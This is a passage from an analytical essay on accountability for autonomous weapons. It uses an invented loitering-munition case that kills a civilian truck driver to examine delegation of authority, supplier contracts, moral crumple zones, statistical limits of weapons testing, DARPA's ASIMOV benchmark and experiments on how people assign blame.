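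The share of matches that are wrong depends on the traffic as well as the weapon. Suppose the munition recognizes a radar vehicle 95 per cent of the time and mistakes one civilian truck in 50 for a radar vehicle. If it passes one radar vehicle and 50 civilian trucks, it will produce on average 0.95 correct matches and one false match, so about half of its matches will be wrong. With only five civilian trucks in the area, about one match in ten will be wrong. The general should therefore set a limit on civilian traffic, because a rule that required only a high match score would allow both searches.

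The next step is delegation. Armed forces usually let junior commanders approve attacks that pose little danger to civilians and reserve the others for more senior officers. In an ordinary strike, the officer with this authority approves a particular target, but for the munition the officer has to approve a set of possible attacks, so the operating limits become part of the authority. The order might permit one engagement against a radar vehicle, inside the marked area, between 14:00 and 14:40, provided that a drone has checked the roads within the past hour. If the launch is delayed until 15:00, the commander no longer has permission and must ask again. The general remains accountable after delegating, because the general chose the conditions and the person who received the authority.

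The order to activate the munition is a separate decision. Bondar and Mande write that a typical drone strike in Ukraine involves three to six people, including a pilot, someone watching the sensors, an engineer, and a commander who decides whether to attack. With the munition, the commander decides before anyone has seen the target. Before launch, the operator can check that the right target profile and limits are loaded, that the clock is correct, and that the order is still valid, but cannot check whether a vehicle 20 kilometres away is a radar.

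Software could make some of these checks automatic. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue that current technical protocols can show that an AI agent had permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. They would register each AI system to an identified person or organisation, attach machine-readable legal terms to it, and test its actions against those terms as they happen. They also apply the idea to defence, treating the mission plan as a machine-readable legal instrument. In the invented case, the munition could be set not to arm if its software version differed from the one in the signed plan. That would prevent some unauthorised launches and leave a good record of the others. But the check would not have caught the misidentification of the civilian truck, because the truck was inside the area, the search had time left, and the munition had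 permission for one engagement.

### What suppliers promise, know and control

A contract for an ordinary weapon specifies what the company must deliver, which acceptance tests the weapon must pass, and who pays to repair defects. Once the army owns the weapon, the manufacturer has little say in how it is used. Companies that supply AI models have been able to ask for more say because they often license their software and continue to run or update it.

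This led to a public dispute in February 2026 between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude. The company wanted its contract to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, arguing that current models were not reliable enough to run such weapons. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use the model for any lawful purpose. When they failed to agree, the government moved to stop using the company's products and labelled it a supply chain risk, and the company sued. The exclusions it sought didn't cover systems that support targeting. IANS, citing *The Washington Post*, reports that the military used an Anthropic chatbot to help identify nearly 1,000 targets on the first day of its war with Iran.

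OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon at about the same time and published part of it. The Pentagon may use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but not to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. This restriction probably rules out less than it seems to, because American policy doesn't require a person to approve each engagement, as Horowitz has explained, and the department can rewrite the policy itself. A supplier that relies on Directive 3000.09, which is under revision, has accepted the customer's judgement about autonomy. OpenAI also said that it would supply its models only through the cloud, which is a more practical limit because a munition that has lost its link can't use them.

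The June memorandum settled the argument in the government's favour, at least for future American contracts. Agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that the armed forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that repeatedly act against this policy. An agency can grant exceptions for up to a year. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* points out that a company could therefore not withdraw a model on its own authority, even if it had safety concerns about the military's use of it.

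One good reason for this rule is that a company can't see the battle, and switching off software during one could kill the soldiers who rely on it. Another is that voters can remove a president but have no influence over a company's board. Bondar and Mande go further and argue that the military should own the software that directs its drones, to protect it from decisions by chief executives. But the company knows its product best, and if it must supply a weapon for every lawful use, it may have to supply it for one in which it expects the weapon to fail. Refusing to sell the weapon for that use is less troubling than switching it off remotely, because the army can buy from another supplier and nobody loses a weapon during a mission.

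How much a company can learn after delivery depends on the product. Staff who can monitor their model in a cloud service may notice a new use or a recurring error. On a classified network they may see little of this, and on a munition that flies without a link they see nothing until the army sends them data. The staff know what was in the training data and which vehicles the software misidentified in tests, while the planner knows the area. They would combine this knowledge only if a contract required it or they talked to each other.

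A sensible contract would therefore give the company duties that match what it knows. The company would have to list known errors at delivery, report new ones within days, and keep old software versions so that investigators could test them. The army would have to acknowledge each warning and send back data from suspected mistakes. The June memorandum requires testing and restricts what suppliers may do to a system, but it doesn't require them to report faults. If the company discovers the problem with crane trucks after delivery, it needs permission to change the software, so it can't fairly be blamed if that permission is delayed. Once the army receives the warning, whoever decides to continue launching is taking a known risk.

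### Who would sign for what in the invented case

The table shows one way to divide the decisions in the invented case. This division is stricter than any of the policies above because every signature depends on specific information. It assumes that the munition has a video link for at least part of its flight.

| Decision | Who makes it | What they must know | What they sign | What record remains |
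|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building the target profile | The supplier's chief engineer | Error rates, and which civilian vehicles confuse the software | A list of known errors | Training data, test results and software version |
| Adopting the munition | Senior defence officials | The list of errors, the test conditions and the result of the legal weapon review | Approval for stated targets and surroundings | Their reasons, conditions and any dissent |
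| Delegating authority | The general in charge of the region | How traffic affects the reliability of a match | Rules of engagement, including a traffic limit | A dated order with an expiry time |
| Setting the operating limits | The planner | The manual's warnings and the current civilian traffic | The area, 40-minute limit, target type and single engagement | Maps, images and the estimate of civilian risk |
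| Ordering the launch | The commander | The planner's estimate, and anything that has changed since | The order to launch | The time, the plan and the commander's reasons |
| Activating the munition | The operator | Whether the profile and limits on board match the order | A pre-launch check | An automatic log of the settings |
| Calling off the dive | The operator, while the link works | When to stop an attack, and how long that takes | Nothing during the flight | Video, match scores and the operator's commands |
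| Investigating the death | An officer from outside the unit | Everything in this table | Findings, with names | A report, including a version for the family |

In the careless version of the case, this arrangement would have made the planner's mistake harder to make. The planner would have had to sign for the traffic estimate and the warning about crane trucks at the same time, and would either have noticed the problem or signed a false statement. In the version with the known risk, the commander's order would appear next to an estimate showing the danger. If nobody could have foreseen the failure, all the signatures might be honest, but the senior officials would still have to explain why they accepted a weapon with some unknown errors, because only they, of the people in the table, could have rejected it.

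Eight sets of records are a lot for one cheap munition. A unit that launches 200 in a day can't write a new plan for each, and officers who sign 200 forms will soon stop reading them. It would be better to sign one authorisation for all launches with the same software, area and traffic, and to cancel it when any of these changes. The general would then have more time for each decision.

### The moral crumple zone

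Even when a table sets out who is responsible for what, people may blame the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame, even if they had little control over what happened. This protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

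One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but the operators thought it was closed because of a light on the control panel, which showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Another example is the Air France jet that crashed in the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked its speed sensors, and the autopilot handed control to pilots who had little practice flying by hand at that height. They stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. In both cases the operators made mistakes, but other people had designed the panel, the training and the handover that made those mistakes likely.

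The munition's operator is in a similar position. Suppose the munition starts its dive 600 metres from the truck, at 60 metres per second. The operator has 10 seconds to notice the match, look at a blurred image, decide that the vehicle is a crane truck and press the button. If the operator is supervising eight munitions and two dive together, there may be no time to examine the second target. Yet the log would show that a human was watching and didn't intervene, which a board of inquiry might find easier to understand than an error in the training data. The operator's name would also be on the activation record, but the officials who let one person supervise eight munitions might not appear in any record of that flight.

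Somebody has to be the last person to check, but the organisation must give that person something useful to check. Nobody should sign for more than they have the authority and information to control. This rule seems right for blame, which depends on what a person could have known and done. An operator can read the order and the loaded profile and refuse to launch if they differ, so the operator can fairly sign that they matched, but not that every vehicle the munition attacks will be a radar.

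Each signature has to cover what the person had a duty to know as well as what they knew, since ignorance would otherwise be an easy excuse. A senior officer may still have to explain something they couldn't control. The general chose the conditions for the search, and requiring the general to appear before a board would keep it from questioning only the operator.

Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, worry about the opposite problem, a "moral buffer" in which the machine weakens people's responsibility. Both problems can occur in the same army. For example, the officials who bought a munition may feel that its software made the mistake, while the operator who had 10 seconds to stop the munition faces a disciplinary hearing.

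Giving the operator a real right to refuse would help with this. If the video is frozen or there are too many munitions to watch, the operator should be able to decline to activate another one, record the reason and pass the decision to the commander. The commander could still order the launch, but would then have to sign as responsible for the lack of supervision. Armies would also have to protect operators who refuse in good faith. If operators lose promotions for refusing, most will sign, and investigators will learn very little from the signature about who was in control.

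## How weapons and their records are tested

A supplier's engineer can list only the errors that testers have found, and everyone who later signs for the munition relies on that list. Testing therefore strongly affects who can fairly be held accountable for the truck driver's death. Testers usually measure how often a weapon attacks the wrong target. They could also check whether an army's records would let an investigator find out why it did, but armies seem to do this rarely, if at all.

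### What a legal review needs from testers

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state to conduct a legal review of any new weapon it studies, develops, acquires or adopts. The United States is not a party to the Protocol but conducts its own reviews, as *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) explains. Reviewers check whether any treaty or customary rule bans or restricts the weapon. They also compare its "normal or expected use" with the rules on attacks, according to *Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security and Defence* (2021).

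With a rifle, the soldier decides whom to shoot, so the reviewer can concentrate on the bullet. The munition's software does part of the work of telling military vehicles from civilian ones, and a lawyer can't assess its expected use without knowing how well it does this. The lawyer needs to know at least:

- how often the munition mistakes each common type of civilian vehicle for a radar vehicle;
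- in what weather, light and terrain the testers measured this;
- how reliably it stays inside its area and stops when its time runs out;
- what it does when smoke hides the target or the link fails;
- whether ordinary operators, and not only engineers, can understand the display and call off an attack.

An article in Lawfare argues that distinction, proportionality and military necessity pose different difficulties for AI and suit different tests. Distinction is the easiest to test, because testers know which vehicles are radars and can count the munition's mistakes. Reasonable commanders disagree about how much civilian harm is excessive, so tests of proportionality can check only whether the munition follows a limit that a commander has set, such as not diving when people are within 50 metres of the target.

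Reviewers can do more than approve or reject a weapon. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* describes reviewers asking for corrections before a second review, restricting how the armed forces may use a weapon, or requiring particular training or rules of engagement. The French Ministry of the Armed Forces' *Opinion on the use of artificial intelligence technologies* (2025) similarly favours limiting AI systems to defined uses for which the armed forces have tested and approved them. Such limits help investigators, because if a munition was launched outside them, somebody must have decided to do that. But a planner has to be able to check the limits, so "fewer than ten civilian trucks an hour" is more usable than "low civilian traffic", which is open to dispute after someone has died.

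The law sets no acceptable error rate, so a reviewer who learns that the munition misidentifies one truck in a thousand still has to decide whether that is good enough, which is partly the moral question that Simpson and Müller raised. The state is also reviewing its own weapon. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) proposes putting outside experts on the review panel for cyber weapons. This would suit the munition too, because an outside engineer has less reason to avoid asking which vehicles the testers left out.

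Reviews also go out of date. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) discusses how to adapt them to technology that changes faster than armed forces do. Khachatryan, writing about applying the laws of war to military AI, recommends recurring reviews with transparent records. Repeating the review seems necessary for a weapon whose software might change every month, but each review can only be as reliable as the new test results the reviewers receive.

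### Simulations, ranges and operational trials

Testers can fly a simulated munition past thousands of simulated trucks overnight, in any weather, without endangering anyone. But a simulation contains only what its programmers thought to include. If they left out low sunlight on wet metal, which caused the unforeseeable version of the invented accident, the munition will pass. *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us*, published by GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, argues from experience with cars that some hidden failures appear only in real-world testing. It warns that relying on simulation alone could lead to "catastrophic oversights" and calls for governments to invest in physical test ranges.

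Testers on a range fly the real sensor over real vehicles. They can fit it to a drone with no warhead and count false matches without destroying any trucks. These tests expose faults in the lens, the wiring or the clock that a simulation would probably miss. But a range may have only a few trucks, parked in expected places, and nobody there is trying to deceive the munition.

In an operational trial, ordinary soldiers use the weapon as they would in war, with incomplete intelligence and an unreliable radio link. Such trials are expensive, so an army can't run many, but they are the most useful kind for accountability because they include the people who use the weapon and can reveal failures that a simulation can't, such as a planner not reading the manual.

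Some systems don't fit the usual test methods. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) collects 240 test practices and identifies eight underlying assumptions about the system under test. It then examines how AI agents, which plan and act with some independence, violate those assumptions. Where no method fills a gap, it names the remaining shortfall and assigns it to a governance mechanism. Munitions testing would benefit from the same practice, because otherwise everyone can assume that somebody else has dealt with whatever the testers couldn't cover.

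### What a clean test result proves

Suppose the munition has an unknown probability *p* of mistaking a civilian truck for a radar vehicle, and that each truck is an independent trial. The probability that it passes *n* trucks without a mistake is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* were 1 per cent, it would pass 300 trucks without a mistake only about 5 per cent of the time, so testers who see this result can be fairly confident that *p* is below 1 per cent.

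To find this limit for any number of clean trials, called the 95 per cent upper bound, set (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and solve for *p*:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is approximately 3/*n*.

The last column of this table applies the bound to a search in which the munition passes 50 civilian trucks.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the error rate per truck | Chance of at least one false match among 50 trucks, if the rate is at the bound |
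|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 99% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 39% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |
| 15,000 | 0.02% | 1% |

The real error rate may be far below the bound. But a commander who knows only that the munition made no mistakes on 300 trucks can't rule out a 39 per cent chance of a false match in this one search. To bring that figure down to 1 per cent, testers would need about 15,000 trials without a mistake.

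Testers could instead count each 40-minute search as one trial, which would measure the risk of a whole mission directly. But 300 searches would take 200 hours of flying, and 3,000 would take 2,000 hours.

If the munition makes one mistake, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, or 1.6 per cent for 300 trials. When the engineers change the software to correct the fault, the 299 clean passes came from a version that the army no longer plans to use, so strictly the testers should start again from zero. They can save money by reusing the old test to look for new faults, but it becomes weaker evidence each time because engineers who know which trucks are in the test may fit the software to them without meaning to.

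A perfect test record can also be the result of luck. If 20 suppliers each offered a munition with a true error rate of 1 per cent, on average one of them would complete 300 trials without a mistake. An army that chose that munition for its perfect record would have bought one no better than the others. Testers also have to report how many real radars the munition finds, since a munition that never attacked anything would make no false matches.

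### Why the result holds only for the conditions tested

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and that the trucks in the war resemble those in the test, and either assumption can easily be wrong.

Suppose the testers fly the munition past ten models of truck, 30 times each, and it makes no mistakes. If its mistakes depend entirely on the model, those 300 passes count as only ten trials, and the upper bound is 26 per cent. The munition might still make mistakes on about a quarter of truck models.

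Even a much larger test can understate the error rate if it leaves out vehicles the munition will meet in use. Suppose the munition has passed 3,000 trucks without a mistake, none of them crane trucks, and the army sends it to an area where one truck in ten is a crane truck. If it mistakes one crane truck in five for a radar vehicle, as in the version of the invented case where the risk is known, its error rate there is at least 2 per cent, or 20 times the bound from the test. With 50 trucks in the area, five of them crane trucks, the chance of at least one false match is about 67 per cent.

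Testing each type of vehicle separately in each set of conditions would take too many flights to be practical. Ten types of vehicle, five kinds of weather and four times of day make 200 combinations, and 300 trials of each would mean 60,000 flights. In practice, testers would have to simulate most of these and use their time on the range to check whether the simulation predicts what happens there.

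Smoke can hide the parts of a truck that distinguish it from a radar vehicle. The munition may still produce a high match score, because the score can measure how closely the visible parts resemble the target profile without accounting for how much is hidden. Engineers can program the munition to break off its attack when an image is unlike anything in its training data, but testers then have to check that rule in smoke too.

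Decoys are even harder to test for, because the enemy chooses them. If enemy soldiers discover that a metal frame of a certain shape attracts the munition, they can put up 20 of them beside a farm. It then hardly matters how many trucks the munition has passed safely, because the enemy is looking for objects that fool it. Khachatryan recommends rigorous adversarial testing of every military AI tool before use, which here would mean paying people to try to deceive the munition. The most useful result would be a list of the tricks that worked, not an error rate. With that list, the commander could stop launches when scouts report metal frames in the fields, and could fairly be asked to explain why they didn't.

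### DARPA's attempt to measure ethical difficulty

In January 2024 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, invited proposals for its *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024). ASIMOV aims to measure how ethically difficult a scenario is for an autonomous weapon and how ready a particular weapon is to deal with it, but does not build weapons itself. The results would be "autonomy readiness levels", modelled on the scales engineers use to grade how mature a technology is.

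Contractors start from the Pentagon's principles that AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. They divide each principle into smaller parts until a computer can measure each part. DARPA's examples include how near people are to the target, whether the weapon can disengage, and whether there is a chain of evidence. Contractors then simulate increasingly difficult scenarios, for instance by reducing communications, changing the rules of engagement or adding enemy deception.

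DARPA planned two phases of 12 months each and set numerical targets for the benchmark. "Coverage" is the share of scenarios that the benchmark can measure, and the target rises from 80 per cent in the first phase to 95 per cent in the second. "Repeatability" is how often it returns the correct level when the scenario changes slightly, and that target rises from 68 to 95 per cent. In DARPA's example, 30 of 50 similar scenarios receive the same score, which gives a repeatability of 60 per cent. But matching scores could all be wrong, and there is no agreed standard of ethical difficulty to check them against. A separate group of advisers on ethics and law is supposed to review the results from a human point of view, which may help with this problem.

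DARPA also acknowledges that synthetic data can't fully reproduce data from real sensors. It says ASIMOV is meant to measure how weapons reason through ethical problems, not how well they recognize objects. This is a serious limitation for the invented case. The munition's decision would have been reasonable if the truck had been a radar vehicle, so it might score well on a test of reasoning alone.

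The benchmark needs "test ports" that let testers see intermediate steps inside the weapon's software as well as its final decision. If an army required the same access in its contracts, its investigators could use it after an accident.

By December 2024, DARPA had awarded seven contracts, each for a different approach (DARPA, 2024). One company, CoVar, received $8 million (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *Military takes on question of when AI is the right thing*). Arizona State University and the University of New South Wales have another contract (ASU News, *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness*, 2025). DARPA's public page for the programme, *ASIMOV*, gives its aims but no results.

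The closest thing to a public result comes from *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026). DARPA funded the work, which uses the same five principles and the same kind of readiness level, though the paper doesn't name ASIMOV. The team tested a simulated drone that searched for military assets, such as a mobile radar. Its task was close to the munition's, except that it reported what it found instead of attacking it.

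Diller and colleagues divided the five principles into 135 measurable observables. They score the difficulty of a scene from 0 to 100 by rating factors such as rain, fog, altitude and time of day, and taking the lowest rating. If the drone is flying high and late in the day but the rain is very light, the scene gets a low score. This is sensible because a drone shouldn't be certified for a storm after succeeding in light rain. But it makes failures harder to interpret, because a scene with a low score may be difficult in every respect except one.

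Diller and colleagues ran the drone through 215 set-ups, varying its direction of approach, how well the targets were hidden, and the number of civilians and how close they were. It recognized military and civilian objects well and usually completed its mission. But it often marked targets near bystanders when it should not have, even in scenes with low difficulty scores. They concluded that nobody should deploy it where civilians are likely to be present. The failure isn't very surprising, because the conditions they list for engaging a target concern how certain and consistent the identification is, and none concerns bystanders. It is still a good argument for their method, because anyone who looked only at the mission success rate would have missed it.

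The scoring can mislead a busy commander who reads only the main score, because a drone can score higher on a worse run. When the drone fails a test, the score leaves out that test's difficulty, and the failure appears only in a separate confidence figure. In the worked example, a drone passes all three tests on its first run and scores 30 with 100 per cent confidence. On its second run it fails the easiest test and scores 50 with 66 per cent confidence.

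*Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) describes another approach, in which a simulated copy of an autonomous weapon runs through two invented kinds of scenario. The result ranks the scenarios by expected utility, meaning how favourable each is for using the weapon. Such a ranking could help a commander choose between two search areas, but it would not show whether either was safe enough. The commander might also have to answer for not choosing a third option, such as sending a crewed aircraft or waiting.

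### Testing whether anyone can explain a failure

An army can also test its people and records by planting a failure in an exercise. In the invented case, the unit could fly the munition without a warhead over a training area. The exercise director secretly loads last month's target profile, arranges for the warning about crane trucks to reach the planner but not the commander, and has a crane truck parked on the route. The director then writes an account of these steps and seals it. After the munition "attacks" the truck, investigators from another unit receive the records, interview the staff and write their findings, which the director compares with the sealed account.

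Based on Horowitz and Scharre's conditions for meaningful human control, the investigators in this exercise would have three main questions: whether people made informed, conscious decisions, whether they had enough information to know that what they were doing was lawful, and whether the weapon was properly designed and tested and its operators properly trained.

They should find out who loaded the old profile, who set the operating limits and who ordered the launch. The answers should identify individuals, not just the unit.

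**Did that person have the information?** Besides confirming that somebody sent the warning, the investigators need to know who received it and whether the recipient opened it before the launch and could have understood it.

**Was there time to abort?** Suppose the munition matches the truck at 14:21:07 and would hit it ten seconds later. The image takes 3.5 seconds to reach the operator's screen, and the munition stops accepting commands two seconds before impact, so the operator has 4.5 seconds to abort. If the clock at the operator's station is four seconds slow, the records will seem to show that the image arrived before the munition matched the truck, and the operator will appear to have had 8.5 seconds. An investigator who doesn't check the clocks might blame an operator who had very little time to react.

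Some exercises should contain no human error. If the investigators still blame the operator, the army has found a moral crumple zone before it harms anyone. Other exercises should have missing records, because a real link may fail when it is most needed. The arithmetic used for weapons tests also applies to investigations, so ten correct ones in a row would show only that the failure rate is probably below 26 per cent.

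After the investigators finish their report, the exercise should continue with a mock board that reads the findings, questions the people involved and decides on consequences. The DKI APCSS chapter warns against confusing traceability with accountability, and an army could reconstruct every second of the flight and still fail to act on the findings. Inspectors could return six months later to see whether the warnings now reach the commander.

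No armed force appears to have published the design and results of such an exercise for an autonomous weapon, nor does SIPRI or the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). UNIDIR's (2026) report on the technology of military AI discusses the technical foundations of accountability but does not test them. *A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), a US Army War College monograph, comes a little closer. It proposes certification, authority, restriction and accountability as the four pillars for using autonomous weapons, and applies them to historical and hypothetical scenarios. This can reveal a missing rule, but not whether a tired officer with a real set of logs could find out who loaded the profile. Armies may run such exercises in secret, but that would still leave outsiders with no evidence that the records work.

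### What the record must contain

States dropped traceability from the UN text in September 2026, so each army decides what to record. To answer the three questions above, investigators of the truck driver's death would need:

- the software version, target profile and operating limits that were on board, and who had approved each of them;
- the order to launch, who gave it, under what authority, and when that authority expired;
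- the estimate of civilian traffic and the date of the images behind it;
- every warning about the munition, with the time at which each person received and opened it;
- the munition's position, its sensor images and its match scores, including for vehicles that it did not attack;
- what appeared on the operator's screen and when, and how many other munitions the operator was supervising;
- every command that the operator sent, when the munition received it, and any gaps in the link;
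- a check that all the clocks agreed;
- any later change to the record, with the name of the person who made it.

Records can easily leave out the vehicles that a munition did not attack. Without them, an army might know that its munitions wrongly hit three trucks last year, but not whether they had encountered 300 civilian trucks or 30,000 without attacking them. It then couldn't calculate an error rate to compare with the one from the tests.

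Most of the logs in the REBAR experiment recorded the drone's movements, the objects it recognized and the decisions of its software, which helps engineers tell a failure of recognition from a failure of reasoning. An army also has to connect these events to people. Khachatryan proposes adding a "responsibility matrix" to each system's logs so that investigators can trace faults to their source, and Blycha and colleagues want records of who authorised an engagement and under what authority. For the munition, such a matrix could list the engineer who approved the target profile next to the profile's version number.

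Investigators must also be able to trust the record, because the people who keep it may be the people under investigation. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) proposed giving every entry a digital signature that nobody can forge, and registering a legal custodian for each autonomous robot. Signatures let anyone detect a changed entry, but they don't prove that the entry was true when it was written. Someone could also delete an entry unnoticed unless each entry contains a code calculated from the one before it.

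The 2014 proposal would let the public read the logs. Armies would reasonably refuse, since an enemy could learn from the logs how to fool the munition. An army could instead send only the codes to an outside body on the day of each flight. The codes would reveal nothing about tactics, but if the army later produced an altered log, the log would not match its code. This check wouldn't help if the munition had never transmitted its images.

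### Chateigner's safeguards and eight past cases

Chateigner proposes named roles, audits with undisclosed benchmarks, tiered thresholds for deployment, and a NATO standard for evaluating military AI, partly because developers can game the usual evaluations.

Keeping benchmarks secret is a good way to prevent suppliers from training their software to the test. If a supplier knows which trucks the army will use in the test, it can train the software on them and pass without making it any better at recognizing other trucks. Auditors who keep their own collection, including crane trucks, would get a more accurate result. But they would have to replace the trucks regularly, because the supplier learns something from every failure. Secrecy also makes it harder for anyone else to judge whether the audit was fair, so the auditors could publish old tests they no longer use.

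An army could set tiered thresholds that require more evidence for more dangerous uses. It might accept 300 trials without a failure for a search over empty desert, 3,000 for farmland and 15,000 for an area with busy roads. The commander would then know which searches the evidence supports, and anyone who approved a search in a higher tier would have to explain why. A NATO standard could save members from repeating the same trials, but it could also lead them all to miss the same problems, so some should keep running their own tests.

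Chateigner checked the safeguards against eight documented cases from 1988 to 2025 by asking what each safeguard would have changed. Every safeguard addressed a type of failure that had happened, but none was enough by itself. In the munition example, preventing the driver's death would take both a hidden test with crane trucks, which might reveal the error, and a named officer responsible for passing the result to the planner.

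The check is weaker evidence than a trial in which some units use the safeguards and others don't. Knowing what went wrong makes it easier to see which safeguard would have helped. Eight failures also can't show how often the safeguards would have delayed a lawful attack that soldiers urgently needed, or how often people would have followed the procedures and still missed the danger.

*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* scores eleven past cyber incidents for meaningful human control, but includes only those that governments or major technology companies have publicly attributed to a state. It acknowledges that this leaves out the harder cases, where the accountability gap could only be wider. Studies of strikes by autonomous weapons probably leave out the harder cases too, because researchers can study only the strikes that left enough evidence for somebody to document.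 A strike is unlikely to be included if the munition kept no record and no journalist could reach the site.

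## Experiments and surveys on blame, judgement and human supervision

An exercise with a planted failure would test a whole unit, but researchers have tested smaller parts of the problem on volunteers. In some experiments, volunteers read about a strike and rate who is responsible for it. In others, they identify targets with a machine's help, and researchers count how often they follow its bad advice. Researchers have also surveyed soldiers and the public about which autonomous weapons they would accept.

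These studies measure whom ordinary people blame. Their judgement matters because they vote and sit on juries, and because a government that fears public anger may look for somebody to dismiss. It doesn't establish who is legally liable, because most participants never see the legal rules.

### Who people blame for a strike

*Responsibility gaps and retributive dispositions* (Kneer and Christen, 2024) reports the experiment closest to the philosophical debate. It adapts Sparrow's example of an aircraft that bombs surrendering soldiers. A general sends an aircraft to attack an enemy metal factory, but the pilot instead bombs a column of surrendering soldiers. Some participants read that the pilot was an experienced human, and the others read that it was an AI system "fully capable of taking its own decisions". Everyone rated, from 1 to 7, how wrong the bombing was and how responsible the pilot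 and the general were. The final sample was 307 people (103 in the United States, 87 in Japan and 117 in Germany), after excluding those who failed an attention test, answered too quickly or were not native speakers.

The table gives the differences between the two versions as Cohen's *d*, which is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of answers. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

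| Rating | Change when the pilot was a robot | All | US | Japan | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness of the bombing | No significant change | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Pilot's moral responsibility | Lower | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 1.22 |
| General's moral responsibility | Higher | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Average for pilot and general | No significant change | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.33 |

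These participants were quite ready to hold a machine morally responsible, although Sparrow expected people to be reluctant to do so. The average responsibility rating for the robot, EMEX2, was above the middle of the scale in the United States and Germany, and close to the middle in Japan. Participants still held Woods far more responsible than the robot.

By contrast, participants held the general more responsible for sending a robot than for sending Woods, the human pilot, although the order was the same. Kneer and Christen write in their abstract that people partially excuse humans who work with such systems. That is true only if one compares the general who sent the robot with the pilot who dropped the bomb, who did different things.

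The philosopher John Danaher had predicted a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish somebody for what a machine did although nobody deserves it. The last row of the table fits this prediction. The average rating for the robot and the general was above the midpoint in all three countries, whereas participants who agreed with Sparrow that nobody was responsible would have given both ratings near 1. Sparrow could accept this result, since his claim was about whom it is just to blame, not whom people do blame. The row is also weaker evidence than it appears that the total stays the same, because an experiment of this size would detect a true difference of 0.16 only about three times in ten.

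In the invented case, EMEX2 knew that the soldiers were surrendering and bombed them anyway, whereas in this story the munition mistook a truck for a radar vehicle. The difference probably matters, because people may blame a machine less for a mistake than for an atrocity. It is hard to guess whether they would then blame the commander more or treat the death as an accident.

*AI in the Sky* (Malle and colleagues, 2019) used a dilemma instead of a crime. In three survey studies, a human drone pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI agent had to choose between launching a missile at a terrorist compound, which put a child's life at risk, and cancelling the strike, which risked a terrorist attack. Of the participants, 72 per cent were comfortable judging the AI morally, but only 51 per cent were comfortable judging the drone. Among those who were, more than 80 per cent thought the strike should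 go ahead, whoever or whatever was deciding. This agrees with the first row of the table and with the wider research summarised in *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?* (Malle and Scheutz, 2021), in which people imposed the same norms on artificial and human agents.

Blame, however, depended on whether the agent launched or cancelled the strike, and the pattern differed between the human pilot and the machines. Malle and colleagues think this is because people more readily see a pilot than a machine as part of a chain of command, whose orders can help to justify what the pilot does. If they are right, people who hear that "the munition selected the truck" may forget that a planner, a commander and several senior officials had approved the search. An army could exploit this by describing its weapon as if it had acted alone.

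In a survey experiment published in 2015, the political scientist James Igoe Walsh found that respondents still held political and military leaders responsible when an autonomous weapon caused harm, and also assigned responsibility to the people who had designed and programmed it. This is reassuring for those who worry that voters will lose interest in a death once a machine is involved. The experiment provides little evidence about whether people hold the state responsible as an institution, because someone can blame a minister for a strike without thinking that the treasury should pay the victim's family.

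Together, these experiments suggest that as a weapon becomes more autonomous, people blame the machine more and the human nearest to it less, while they blame the commander who sent it as much as before or possibly more. Research outside the military supports the shift from the nearest human to the machine. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants attributed a harm more to an AI than to its user (78.4 versus 45 on a 100-point scale) when the AI had chosen the harmful means itself. But none of the strike experiments measures blame for the machine, the operator, the commander and the state on the same scale, so the complete pattern is a guess.

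Kneer and Christen mention a contrary experiment by Feier and colleagues, in which superiors escaped more punishment by delegating a task to a machine than to a human. They call this consistent with their own results, but it seems to conflict with them, since their participants judged the general more harshly for sending the robot. The results may differ because one study asked people to rate someone's moral responsibility for a massacre, while the other asked them to decide how much to punish someone for a delegated task that went badly. Experiments on cars also conflict. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) reports that one experiment found less blame for the automated member of a driving team when both drivers had erred, while another found more blame for automated drivers in every situation it tested. Perhaps this is because a scenario with two careless drivers gives people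 a human to blame, which a scenario with only one car may not.

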